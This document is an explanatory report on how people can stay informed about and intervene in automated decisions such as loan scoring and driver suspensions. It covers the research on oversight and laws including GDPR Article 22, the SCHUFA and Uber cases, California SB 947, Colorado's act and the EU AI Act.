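# Keeping people informed and able to intervene in automated decisions

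## What people need in order to intervene

Banks, employers, public agencies and carmakers use automated systems to make many decisions that people used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, whether to suspend a courier's account, or when a car should brake. An automated decision is one that a system makes without any human involvement that could change the result. To intervene is to stop, correct or reverse what the system does, or to get someone else to do so. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point to decades of research in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production on keeping people informed and able to intervene.

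Take a bank whose scoring system refuses a woman's loan application. Her credit file shows a missed payment that she in fact made on time, and the false entry costs her enough points to put her below the bank's cut-off. The software has added up the points correctly, so nothing at the bank looks amiss. The applicant is the person best placed to spot the mistake, and whether she can do anything about it depends on five conditions:

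1. She knows that a system made the decision.
2. She understands enough about the decision to see what is wrong with it.
3. She has time to act before the refusal does its harm.
4. She has a means of acting, such as a form, a phone number or a clerk with access to the file.
5. Her act can change the result.

If any one of these fails, the other four do her little good. If she doesn't know that software made the decision, she can still complain, but she will probably assume an officer weighed her circumstances and argue about those. If she knows about the software but not the missed payment, she may send in payslips, and the bank will compute the same score again. A full explanation doesn't help if the seller of the flat wants an answer by Friday and the correction takes a month, or if the letter gives no address for complaints. Even with all of this, she may lose because the clerk who reads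 her complaint can only rerun the score on the same file. A bank therefore can't make up for a phone line that doesn't work with a better letter, and the number of letters it sends is a poor measure of whether its customers can get a mistake corrected.

Research on the people who oversee systems has produced a similar list. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means that they understand the situation well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, including which act would avert the harm. Self-control means that they can choose a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions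 means, roughly, that they want to avert the risk.

The applicant's knowledge and understanding fall under epistemic access, while her means of acting and the effect of her actions fall under causal power. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". A complaints form that nobody reads would also count. Self-control and fitting intentions matter more for people whose job is to watch a system than for the applicant, who already has reason to care about her own loan. Employers have some influence over both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of work, recommends making oversight jobs motivating and satisfying, but notes that design may not stop someone with conflicting interests.

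### Who intervenes

The applicant is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. Decision subjects often know facts that nobody else does, but they may not know that a system made the decision, or understand how, unless the institution tells them.

A supervisor watches a running system and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and through camera feeds. Such a person knows that a machine is acting and usually has a control to stop it. The difficulty is understanding what is happening at the critical moment and having time left to respond. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and this idleness makes it harder for a supervisor to keep track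 of events. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing self-driving vehicles on a shift so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, leaving the supervisor without the self-control to use a working stop button well.

Reviewers, such as a loan officer who checks refusals or a radiologist who corrects machine-written reports, examine one output at a time, before or after it takes effect. They have little time for each because there are so many. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a day needs about 167 hours of staff time daily to give each one ten minutes of human attention. Thirty seconds each takes a little over eight hours, but allows only a glance at each application. Understanding is also hard because the reviewer often sees the same information the software used. If an applicant's file contains a false entry, even a careful reading of the file will confirm the score,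 and the loan officer has nothing to compare it with unless the applicant can contact them.

Finally, bystanders are people affected by a system they neither use nor supervise, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of an automated car. Every condition for intervening is hard for bystanders to meet, and the hardest is having a means of acting. The pedestrian has no controls to operate and perhaps a second to act, so her safety depends on the car's design and on whoever is supervising it.

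### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and may intervene. Baum and Laux liken the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If a bank's refusals wait in a queue until an officer signs them, none go out on a day when the officer is ill. If they go out at midnight unless the officer withdraws them, they all go out that day, including any mistaken ones.

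An officer whose signature is required is in the loop even if they sign everything unread, so being in the loop guarantees little. Baum and Laux argue that someone who approves every case without exercising judgment oversees nothing. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection.

A person can also have different kinds of control over different functions of the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car waits for the driver to confirm a lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. The car chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so for routing the driver is on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, so the driver can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, perhaps within legal limits. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control.

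They also describe a slower form of supervision, in which someone reads logs or audits decisions every week and adjusts the system for the future. The auditor might discover that one creditor has been reporting payments wrongly and prevent the same error for the next hundred applicants, but an applicant who was already refused would stay refused unless somebody reopened her case.

### Levels of automation

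Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a finer scale, with ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. These levels became the field's standard vocabulary. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, describes them in plain language, roughly as follows, from low to high.

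| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system's own rules call for it |
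| 10 | Acts with no human part at all |

Software that recommends which students a university should admit, but lets the committee disregard its advice, is low on the scale, at level 4. A bank system that sends refusals after 24 hours unless an officer objects is in the middle, at level 6. Emergency braking is high on the scale, at level 7 or above, depending on what the car reports to the driver afterwards.

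The steps between levels on the scale are not equal. Baum and Laux point out that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the action does not happen if the person says nothing, but from level 6 on, it goes ahead. A bank that replaces "approve" with "object within 24 hours" has moved up only one level, but its officer must now act to stop a decision rather than to allow it.

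A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the system has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the loan case, the system fetches the credit file, computes a score, selects "refuse" and sends the letter. If the bank handed the choice back to an officer, that stage would drop to level 4. The bank could still wrongly refuse the applicant, because the false entry came in with the credit file and nobody was checking the information the system acquired.

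Under the FAA standard, automation should go no further than level 4 on the scale, suggesting a preferred option, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. This leaves the decision to a person but doesn't ensure that they have the time and understanding to disagree.

### Reasons to keep people able to intervene

The most common argument is that people catch errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways they might do so, each more demanding than the last. A person may take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, may detect and override particular wrong outputs, or may work with the system so that the pair does better than either alone. There is some evidence for each of the last two. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators found mistakes made by automated systems. They also describe a technique in which the software produces a set of answers that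 has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The system proceeds by itself if the set holds a single answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. On certain tasks, the joint decisions were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. But a case reaches a person only when the software's confidence is low, so the technique would not have helped the loan applicant if the software's confidence in her score was high.

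Fair treatment is another reason for oversight. People may be better than software at judging unusual cases and at considering social norms and ethics. Sterz and colleagues present these as hopes behind oversight rather than established results. But part of the argument doesn't depend on accuracy. An applicant with a true story has a claim to be heard by somebody who can act on it, even if most such stories change nothing.

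The argument from accountability is that someone should answer for a decision that harms a person. Philosophers commonly hold that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if they had a causal connection to it, knew enough about the situation and acted with some autonomy. Sterz and colleagues note that these are the same as their own conditions for effective oversight, except that theirs also include a condition on intentions. If they are right, an institution that wants an officer to be accountable for a decision has to give the officer the information and power that would make the decision their own, not just put their name on it.

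### The case against

Critics reply that people often make decisions worse. Some accept automated outputs without checking them enough, a tendency known as automation bias, while others trust their own judgment too much and override correct outputs. Baum and Laux cite experimental work by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed how people decided and in some cases made their decisions less accurate or less fair, even though they formally had the final say. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that institutions often bring in a system because human judgment is flawed, then appoint the same humans to correct it. They call the research on oversight mixed overall, which seems fair. The results depend heavily on the task and on what information the person has that the system lacks.

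People also need time to intervene. ARI, a US policy group, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack it authorizes, because good interfaces and training don't help someone who has no time to think. A five-second delay would be dangerous in emergency braking, and five seconds is far too short to review a credit file. The minimum therefore has to vary by function, and for some functions the only workable time to intervene is beforehand.

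Discretion can also make decisions less consistent, because two loan officers may treat identical files differently, while a scoring rule gives them the same score. It can favour applicants who know how to press their case. These are real drawbacks, but consistency is worth less when the record is false, since the rule will then wrongly refuse the applicant every time she applies.

The most serious objection is that oversight can legitimize a faulty system when the overseer is there in name only. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. If the bank's officer has thirty seconds per file and cannot amend a record, the bank can still tell the applicant that a member of staff reviewed her case, and can blame that person when the mistake comes out. People in this position seem to sense the mismatch. *Don't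 blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had such a choice. This is evidence of how overseers see their own role, and an employer or a court may see it differently.

None of this shows that institutions should take people out of automated decisions. In the loan case, removing them would leave the false entry in place. Green, whose survey of 41 policy documents Sterz and colleagues discuss, thinks anyone who requires people to oversee a given system should first have evidence that they can. For the bank, that would mean testing whether its officers catch false records before it counts them as a safeguard.

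## When the law treats a decision as automated

How the law classifies a bank's decision determines whether a refused loan applicant can demand a human reviewer, or even learn that software scored her. European data protection law gives her the most rights if nobody at the bank took any real part in the refusal. If an officer read her file and reached their own view, she keeps general rights, such as the right to have false data corrected, but loses the special protection against automated decisions. The same false entry may have led to the refusal in both cases. Some newer statutes instead grant rights whenever a system's output influenced the decision enough, regardless of what the officer did. Disputes therefore tend to be about what the staff did and how much the score influenced the decision, which applicants can rarely observe.

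### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

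A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the loss of a benefit or the end of a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The loan applicant's case therefore qualifies, while the choice of which advertisement to show her usually would not. The test concerns the consequence for the person, whether or not anyone calls the system artificial intelligence (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

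The wording suggests a right that somebody has to invoke, but European regulators and the EU Court of Justice read it as a prohibition. A bank that refuses loans by software alone breaks the law from the first refusal, even if nobody objects, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the institution.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
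- The person has given explicit consent.

An institution that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide the safeguards. An institution may fully automate a decision that uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in either case.

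The contract exception causes the most trouble because of the word "necessary". A bank has to decide whether to lend before it can sign a loan agreement, but it could give that decision to an officer. In their 2018 guidelines, the European regulators read necessity narrowly and expected an institution to show that no less intrusive method would work. They accepted, however, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software for the initial screening. A bank with 1,000 applications a day can make a similar argument, though a regulator might reply that the bank could send only the refusals to staff.

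### When a credit score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau. The bureau can then say that it only supplied a number, while the lender can say that its own staff made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this reasoning in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21).

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving a negative score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide information about the data behind the score and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. A German administrative court then asked the EU court whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

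The EU judges held that "decision" in Article 22 is a broad term that includes the result of a calculation about a person's ability to pay. SCHUFA calculated the score by profiling and without human involvement, so the processing was solely automated. The German court had found that an insufficient score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant. The judges concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

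They also pointed out a practical problem with treating the score as only a preparatory step. The lender would have to explain the logic behind the decision to the applicant, but only the bureau would have that information, and it would have no duty to share it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on the bureau, which can fulfil it. This helps an applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment, because the bureau holds both the entry and the formula.

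Under the ruling, whether a bureau such as SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how a lender later uses its score, which the bureau may not be able to observe. The same score could count as a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically and as information when another weighs it against payslips and savings. The judges set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, so it is hard to say whether a lender that departs from the score in one case out of five meets that test. A bureau can reduce the uncertainty by asking lenders how they use its scores, but it has to rely on their answers.

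The court left the German judges to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring under one of the exceptions, but expressed serious doubts about the German provision. Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scoring practices. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

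### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software shut drivers out of their accounts, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The case started in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a collective complaint in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the number of complainants as 171. The Dutch authority led the investigation, in cooperation with CNIL, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

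The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that the software could flag drivers for appearing to take needless detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary blocks and, if they persisted, to permanent ones.

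The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and had not told drivers as much about them as Article 13 requires. For the Article 22 breach, CNIL's summary cites a complete absence of human intervention, and effects that were significant because a blocked driver can't take rides or earn money. Because no human was involved, the authority did not need to settle how much human involvement would have been enough. It also counted temporary blocks, which can deprive a driver of income even if the account is later restored, so a company can't assume that a decision is minor because it may soon reverse it.

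Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. It told Sterling that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. It told the Associated Press (2026) that it had discontinued the policies years ago. The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

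Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and points to the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and one ground for deactivation. It excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it can't show how many people the system affected overall. It does suggest that permanent removals for low ratings were rare relative to the size of Uber's workforce, which a court could consider when assessing the amount.

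The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The GDPR caps fines at 4 per cent of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion in this case, and PPC Land calculates that the fine comes to 1.85 per cent. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was being challenged by May 2026. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action for compensation.

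### How much human involvement is enough

A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 by involving a person, which gives it a reason to involve someone only as a formality. To prevent this, the European regulators' 2018 guidelines require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, when it ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber argued that its staff had examined suspected fraud before it closed drivers' accounts, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges were not persuaded that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which can produce its instructions, its training material and a record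 of each review, while a driver cannot know what happened in its fraud team. Uber's denial that it automated permanent deactivations may depend on the same kind of evidence.

The Dutch regulator addressed this point in draft guidance released for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's summary, reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the system and must use it when the case warrants. The second requirement matters because authority is easy to grant on paper. A loan officer may have the power to reverse any refusal but never do so because the bank measures how many files they finish in an hour.

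California's privacy regulator has written its test into regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which covers many larger businesses. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business avoids that classification only if its human reviewer meets three conditions:

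- The reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Even a senior officer who signs refusals without reading them doesn't meet the condition about analysis. A trainee who studies every file but has orders to follow the score lacks authority. These conditions correspond fairly closely to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. But the test establishes only that a person took part in the decision, and an officer who meets all three conditions can still miss a false entry in the file.

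In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. European regulators had already interpreted "solely" in a similar way. The larger change is to the legal basis for automated decisions. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that a company in Britain can now rely on its legitimate interests, whereas one in the EU needs a contract, a legal authorisation or consent. The British rules remain stricter for sensitive data.

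A British company that relies on this basis must still tell people about its automated decisions and let them contest those decisions, including through human review. Mills & Reeve therefore warn against assuming that Uber's process would have been lawful in Britain. In effect, British law has moved much of the protection from before the decision to after it. Protection after the decision is less useful to a driver who needs the income this week than to an applicant who has the time and confidence to complain.

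A regulator applying any of these tests could look at how long staff spend on a case and how often they depart from the system's output. Neither number is conclusive. Staff who reverse one refusal in 500 may be rubber-stamping, or the system may be right nearly every time.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, distinguishes degrees of reliance more explicitly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. It applies to private and public employers of any size when they discipline or dismiss employees. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) defines an automated decision system as a computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion and that materially affects people. The definition excludes spam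 filters, calculators and databases.

The employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the output:

- An employer may not rely solely on the system.
- An employer that relies primarily on the system must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
- An employer for which the output plays a smaller part has no duty to corroborate it or to tell the employee about it.

Corroboration means checking the decision against the data behind the output or other relevant information. The act lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

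Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded half the usual number of parcels. If the scanner was faulty, a manager would find out by counting the parcels on the packing bench, but rereading the scanner log would only confirm the mistake. Rereading the log may still satisfy the act, which accepts the data "used to produce" the output as a means of corroboration. Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) takes the view that rubber-stamping won't satisfy the act. That seems right for a manager who checks nothing, but it is less clear for one who checks only the faulty data.

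The employer must also send a written notice when it tells the employee of a decision for which it relied primarily on a system. The notice must be a separate message, written plainly in the language the employer normally uses with its staff. It must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. It must name a human contact, mention the employee's right to a description of their own data that the system used, and explain that the employer may not retaliate.

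All of this depends on the phrase "primarily relies", which the act does not define. Crowell & Moring expect it to be the main dispute in early cases. An employer that believes it gave the output 40 per cent of the weight will send no notice, and the employee may never learn that there was anything to dispute. The act partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows in legal proceedings that the employer used a system, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on it, or that it complied. This gives employers a reason to keep records, but it helps an employee only after a case has begun.

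Under SB 947, California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can bring civil actions. The penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can also grant injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. The National Law Review (2026) criticises this as too weak. Employees can sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under another California statute, but they can't claim lost wages or compensation for distress under SB 947. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 200 people would face $100,000 in civil penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation.

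The successive versions on CalMatters' page show that earlier drafts were broader. One required notice whenever a system assisted in a decision, and another would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The drafts also covered "workers" and account deactivation, whereas the final act covers employees, discipline and termination. SB 947 therefore does not protect a Californian driver who works as an independent contractor if software closes the driver's account, which is what happened to the drivers in the Uber case. Employers and unions can also waive the act through an agreement that does so explicitly and provides its own protection against algorithmic management. The act also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with certain federal aviation, defence and space requirements.

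### Laws that apply even when a person decides

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets a lower threshold, giving people rights when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with special rules for some insurers and health-care bodies. It therefore applies when a loan officer gives serious weight to a credit score before refusing a loan, even if the officer reads the whole file.

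As a remedy after an adverse outcome, the applicant can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. They must also consider available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The requirement to consider primary evidence goes further than SB 947, because a reviewer who must look at a bank statement may notice that the payment recorded as missed went through. The applicant can have the false entry corrected but has no right to correct the score itself.

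However, the act excludes advertising, content moderation and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and its employment provisions concern employer-employee relationships. Automatic suspensions of self-employed drivers for suspected fraud would probably fall outside the act for both reasons.

The start of Colorado's new act is also uncertain. It replaces an earlier statute, SB 24-205, which never took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the legislature dropped duties such as conducting annual impact assessments and taking reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already sued over the old one. In April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of the implementing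 rules to seek an injunction, and extended the order to any replacement statute. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state can't investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterwards.

Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that Colorado's law department adopted the final rules in November 2026. The 28 days therefore run into December, and if xAI files, enforcement is unlikely to begin on 1 January. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals have no new right to sue under it, so for now nobody can make companies comply. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) also describes a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency,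 suggesting that federal law may override even this narrower act.

The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses the gap that the Californian and Colorado acts leave for app-based workers. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees, and cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Uber's temporary blocks would have broken that rule, however brief they were. Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and workers' protection will depend on how each country does so.

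Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists areas in which a system can count as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, dismissal and access to public benefits. A developer can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if the system profiles people. Adding an officer at the end of the process doesn't remove the high-risk duties, which include designing the system so that people can oversee it. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

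### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025 and separate from the AI Omnibus, would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which institutions may make them. The contract, legal authorisation and consent grounds would remain, and so would the right to human intervention. But an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

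The proposal has not yet changed the law that courts apply. PPC Land still called it a proposal when the Dutch authority announced the Uber fine, and in November 2026 Mills & Reeve described Article 22 in its original form, as an individual right with three exceptions.

The Commission bases its argument on legal certainty. If "necessary" were read strictly, almost no contract would qualify for the exception, making it useless, because a bank could always hire more officers. Customers may also prefer an answer in seconds, and they could still ask for a person afterwards. The Commission would have institutions choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

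Opponents can reply that the strict reading makes an institution justify automation before anyone is harmed, while the proposal would leave the person affected to ask for human review after a refusal. People who don't know that a system made the decision, or who can't wait for a review, would lose most. Changing a right to a permission could also encourage courts to read the exceptions more generously, even if the list of grounds stays the same.

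PPC Land suggests that Uber's conduct would have been analyzed differently under the new text. This is plausible for the contract exception, because Uber could have argued that automatic suspension was necessary for its agreements with drivers without explaining why staff couldn't make the decision. Uber would still have had to offer human intervention and a way to contest each decision, and the finding that it told drivers too little doesn't depend on Article 22. The new text matters most for routine, high-volume decisions such as small loans, where the bank's main reason for leaving out a person is cost.

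The table sets out the laws as they stood in late November 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Main rights and duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effect | Prohibition with three exceptions; human intervention and contestation under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human review and contestation | In force |
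| California, CCPA regulations | Significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based solely or primarily on a system's output | Ban on sole reliance; corroboration, notice and description of data for primary reliance | 1 July 2027 |
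| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, correction of data and human review | 1 January 2027; court order delays enforcement |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated system takes or supports decisions about platform workers | Human decision on account restrictions, suspensions and terminations; explanation and review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
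| EU AI Act, Annex III | High-risk use of an AI system | Duties on developers and users of the system, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

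## Telling people that a system is deciding

The refused loan applicant can use her legal rights only if she knows that software scored her. She can't see the bank's software at work, so somebody has to tell her. A notice is a message informing a person that an institution is using, or has used, an automated system to make a decision about them. The four kinds of notice differ mainly in when they reach people.

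| Kind of notice | Who provides it | Where it appears | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | A public body | A website or annual report listing its systems | Find out that a system exists and question its use |
| Before use | The institution that will decide | An application form, job advertisement or privacy notice | Check records, opt out where the law allows it, or apply elsewhere |
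| During an interaction | The system's maker or the organisation running it | A chat window, a phone line or a sign | Ask for a person, or rely less on the answers |
| After a decision | The institution that decided | A letter, email or account message | Correct data, ask for a review or appeal |

An institution may owe people several notices about the same system. A warning on a bank's application form could prompt an applicant to check her credit file before she applies, while a letter after a refusal gives her a specific decision to dispute.

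### Public registers

New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. According to City & State (2026), a spokesperson for the city's technology office said that the March 2026 edition documented a record number of tools. Because the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, readers can't tell whether agencies are using more of them or reporting more of the ones they already had.

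New York State must also keep a public inventory. An account of a state audit, reposted in Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), describes an agency that said it wasn't using AI, based on its own view of what counted as AI. Another agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice software it used to confirm people's identities. An inventory entry would show that the software exists, but wouldn't warn callers that it might fail to recognise them.

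The EU's AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in a public database. Registers like these are most useful to journalists, researchers and lawyers, who can compare systems and ask why an agency needs one. They rarely help an individual, who would have to suspect that a system was involved before looking it up and still wouldn't know whether it had been used in her case. The loan applicant wouldn't find her bank in either of the New York lists, which cover only public agencies.

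### Notice before a decision

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the person supplies the data, as when the applicant uploads her payslips, and the bank must inform her at that moment. Article 14 applies when the data comes from elsewhere, such as a creditor reporting to a credit bureau, and the organisation must then inform the person within a reasonable period, at most one month. There are exceptions, for instance if informing people would take disproportionate effort. Under both articles, the organisation must disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, and give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences for the person.

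Most organisations disclose their use of automated decisions in a privacy notice, alongside details of cookies, storage periods and data transfers. A bank can therefore meet the requirement on when to tell applicants with a paragraph that they scroll past. If an officer takes a real part in each refusal, the bank doesn't have to include that paragraph.

Article 26(11) of the AI Act will close part of this gap when the high-risk duties begin. An organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to its use. The duty therefore applies even when an officer weighs the system's score before deciding. The article gives little detail on what the notice must contain, but the act's preamble mentions the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

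California's pre-use notice must tell people that a business uses the technology, that they may opt out, and that they may ask for "access", meaning a plain-language account of how the system works and how the business uses its output, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026). The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human. Another covers some hiring decisions, but Mondaq points out that the business must still give notice. A job applicant may therefore learn that software will rank her and be able to avoid it only by applying elsewhere.

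Colorado's statute requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice before a company uses a system to materially influence a decision. The company can comply by posting a prominent public notice, or a link near where the transaction happens, without sending anything to the applicant. The notice must also include instructions for getting more information.

Early notice is useful because a person can still change what goes into the decision. If the bank's form said that software would read the applicant's credit file and that a single missed payment could lead to refusal, she would have a reason to look at the file first. If the form said only "we may use automated means to assess your application", she would learn about the system but have no reason to check her file.

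### Notice during an interaction

Article 50 of the AI Act covers systems that deal with people directly, such as chatbots and automated phone agents. The provider must design the system so that people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. An organisation that uses AI to read people's emotions or sort them by biometric features must also inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some lawful uses against crime. This is one of the few duties that help bystanders, such as a shopper in front of a camera who has signed no form and has no account with the shop.

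A 2026 Colorado act similarly requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are interacting with AI and not with humans (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). A draft of the state's rules would have kept this disclaimer continuously visible to minors (MultiState, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, 2026). A single message at the start of a long conversation is easy to forget, though people may also stop noticing a permanent label.

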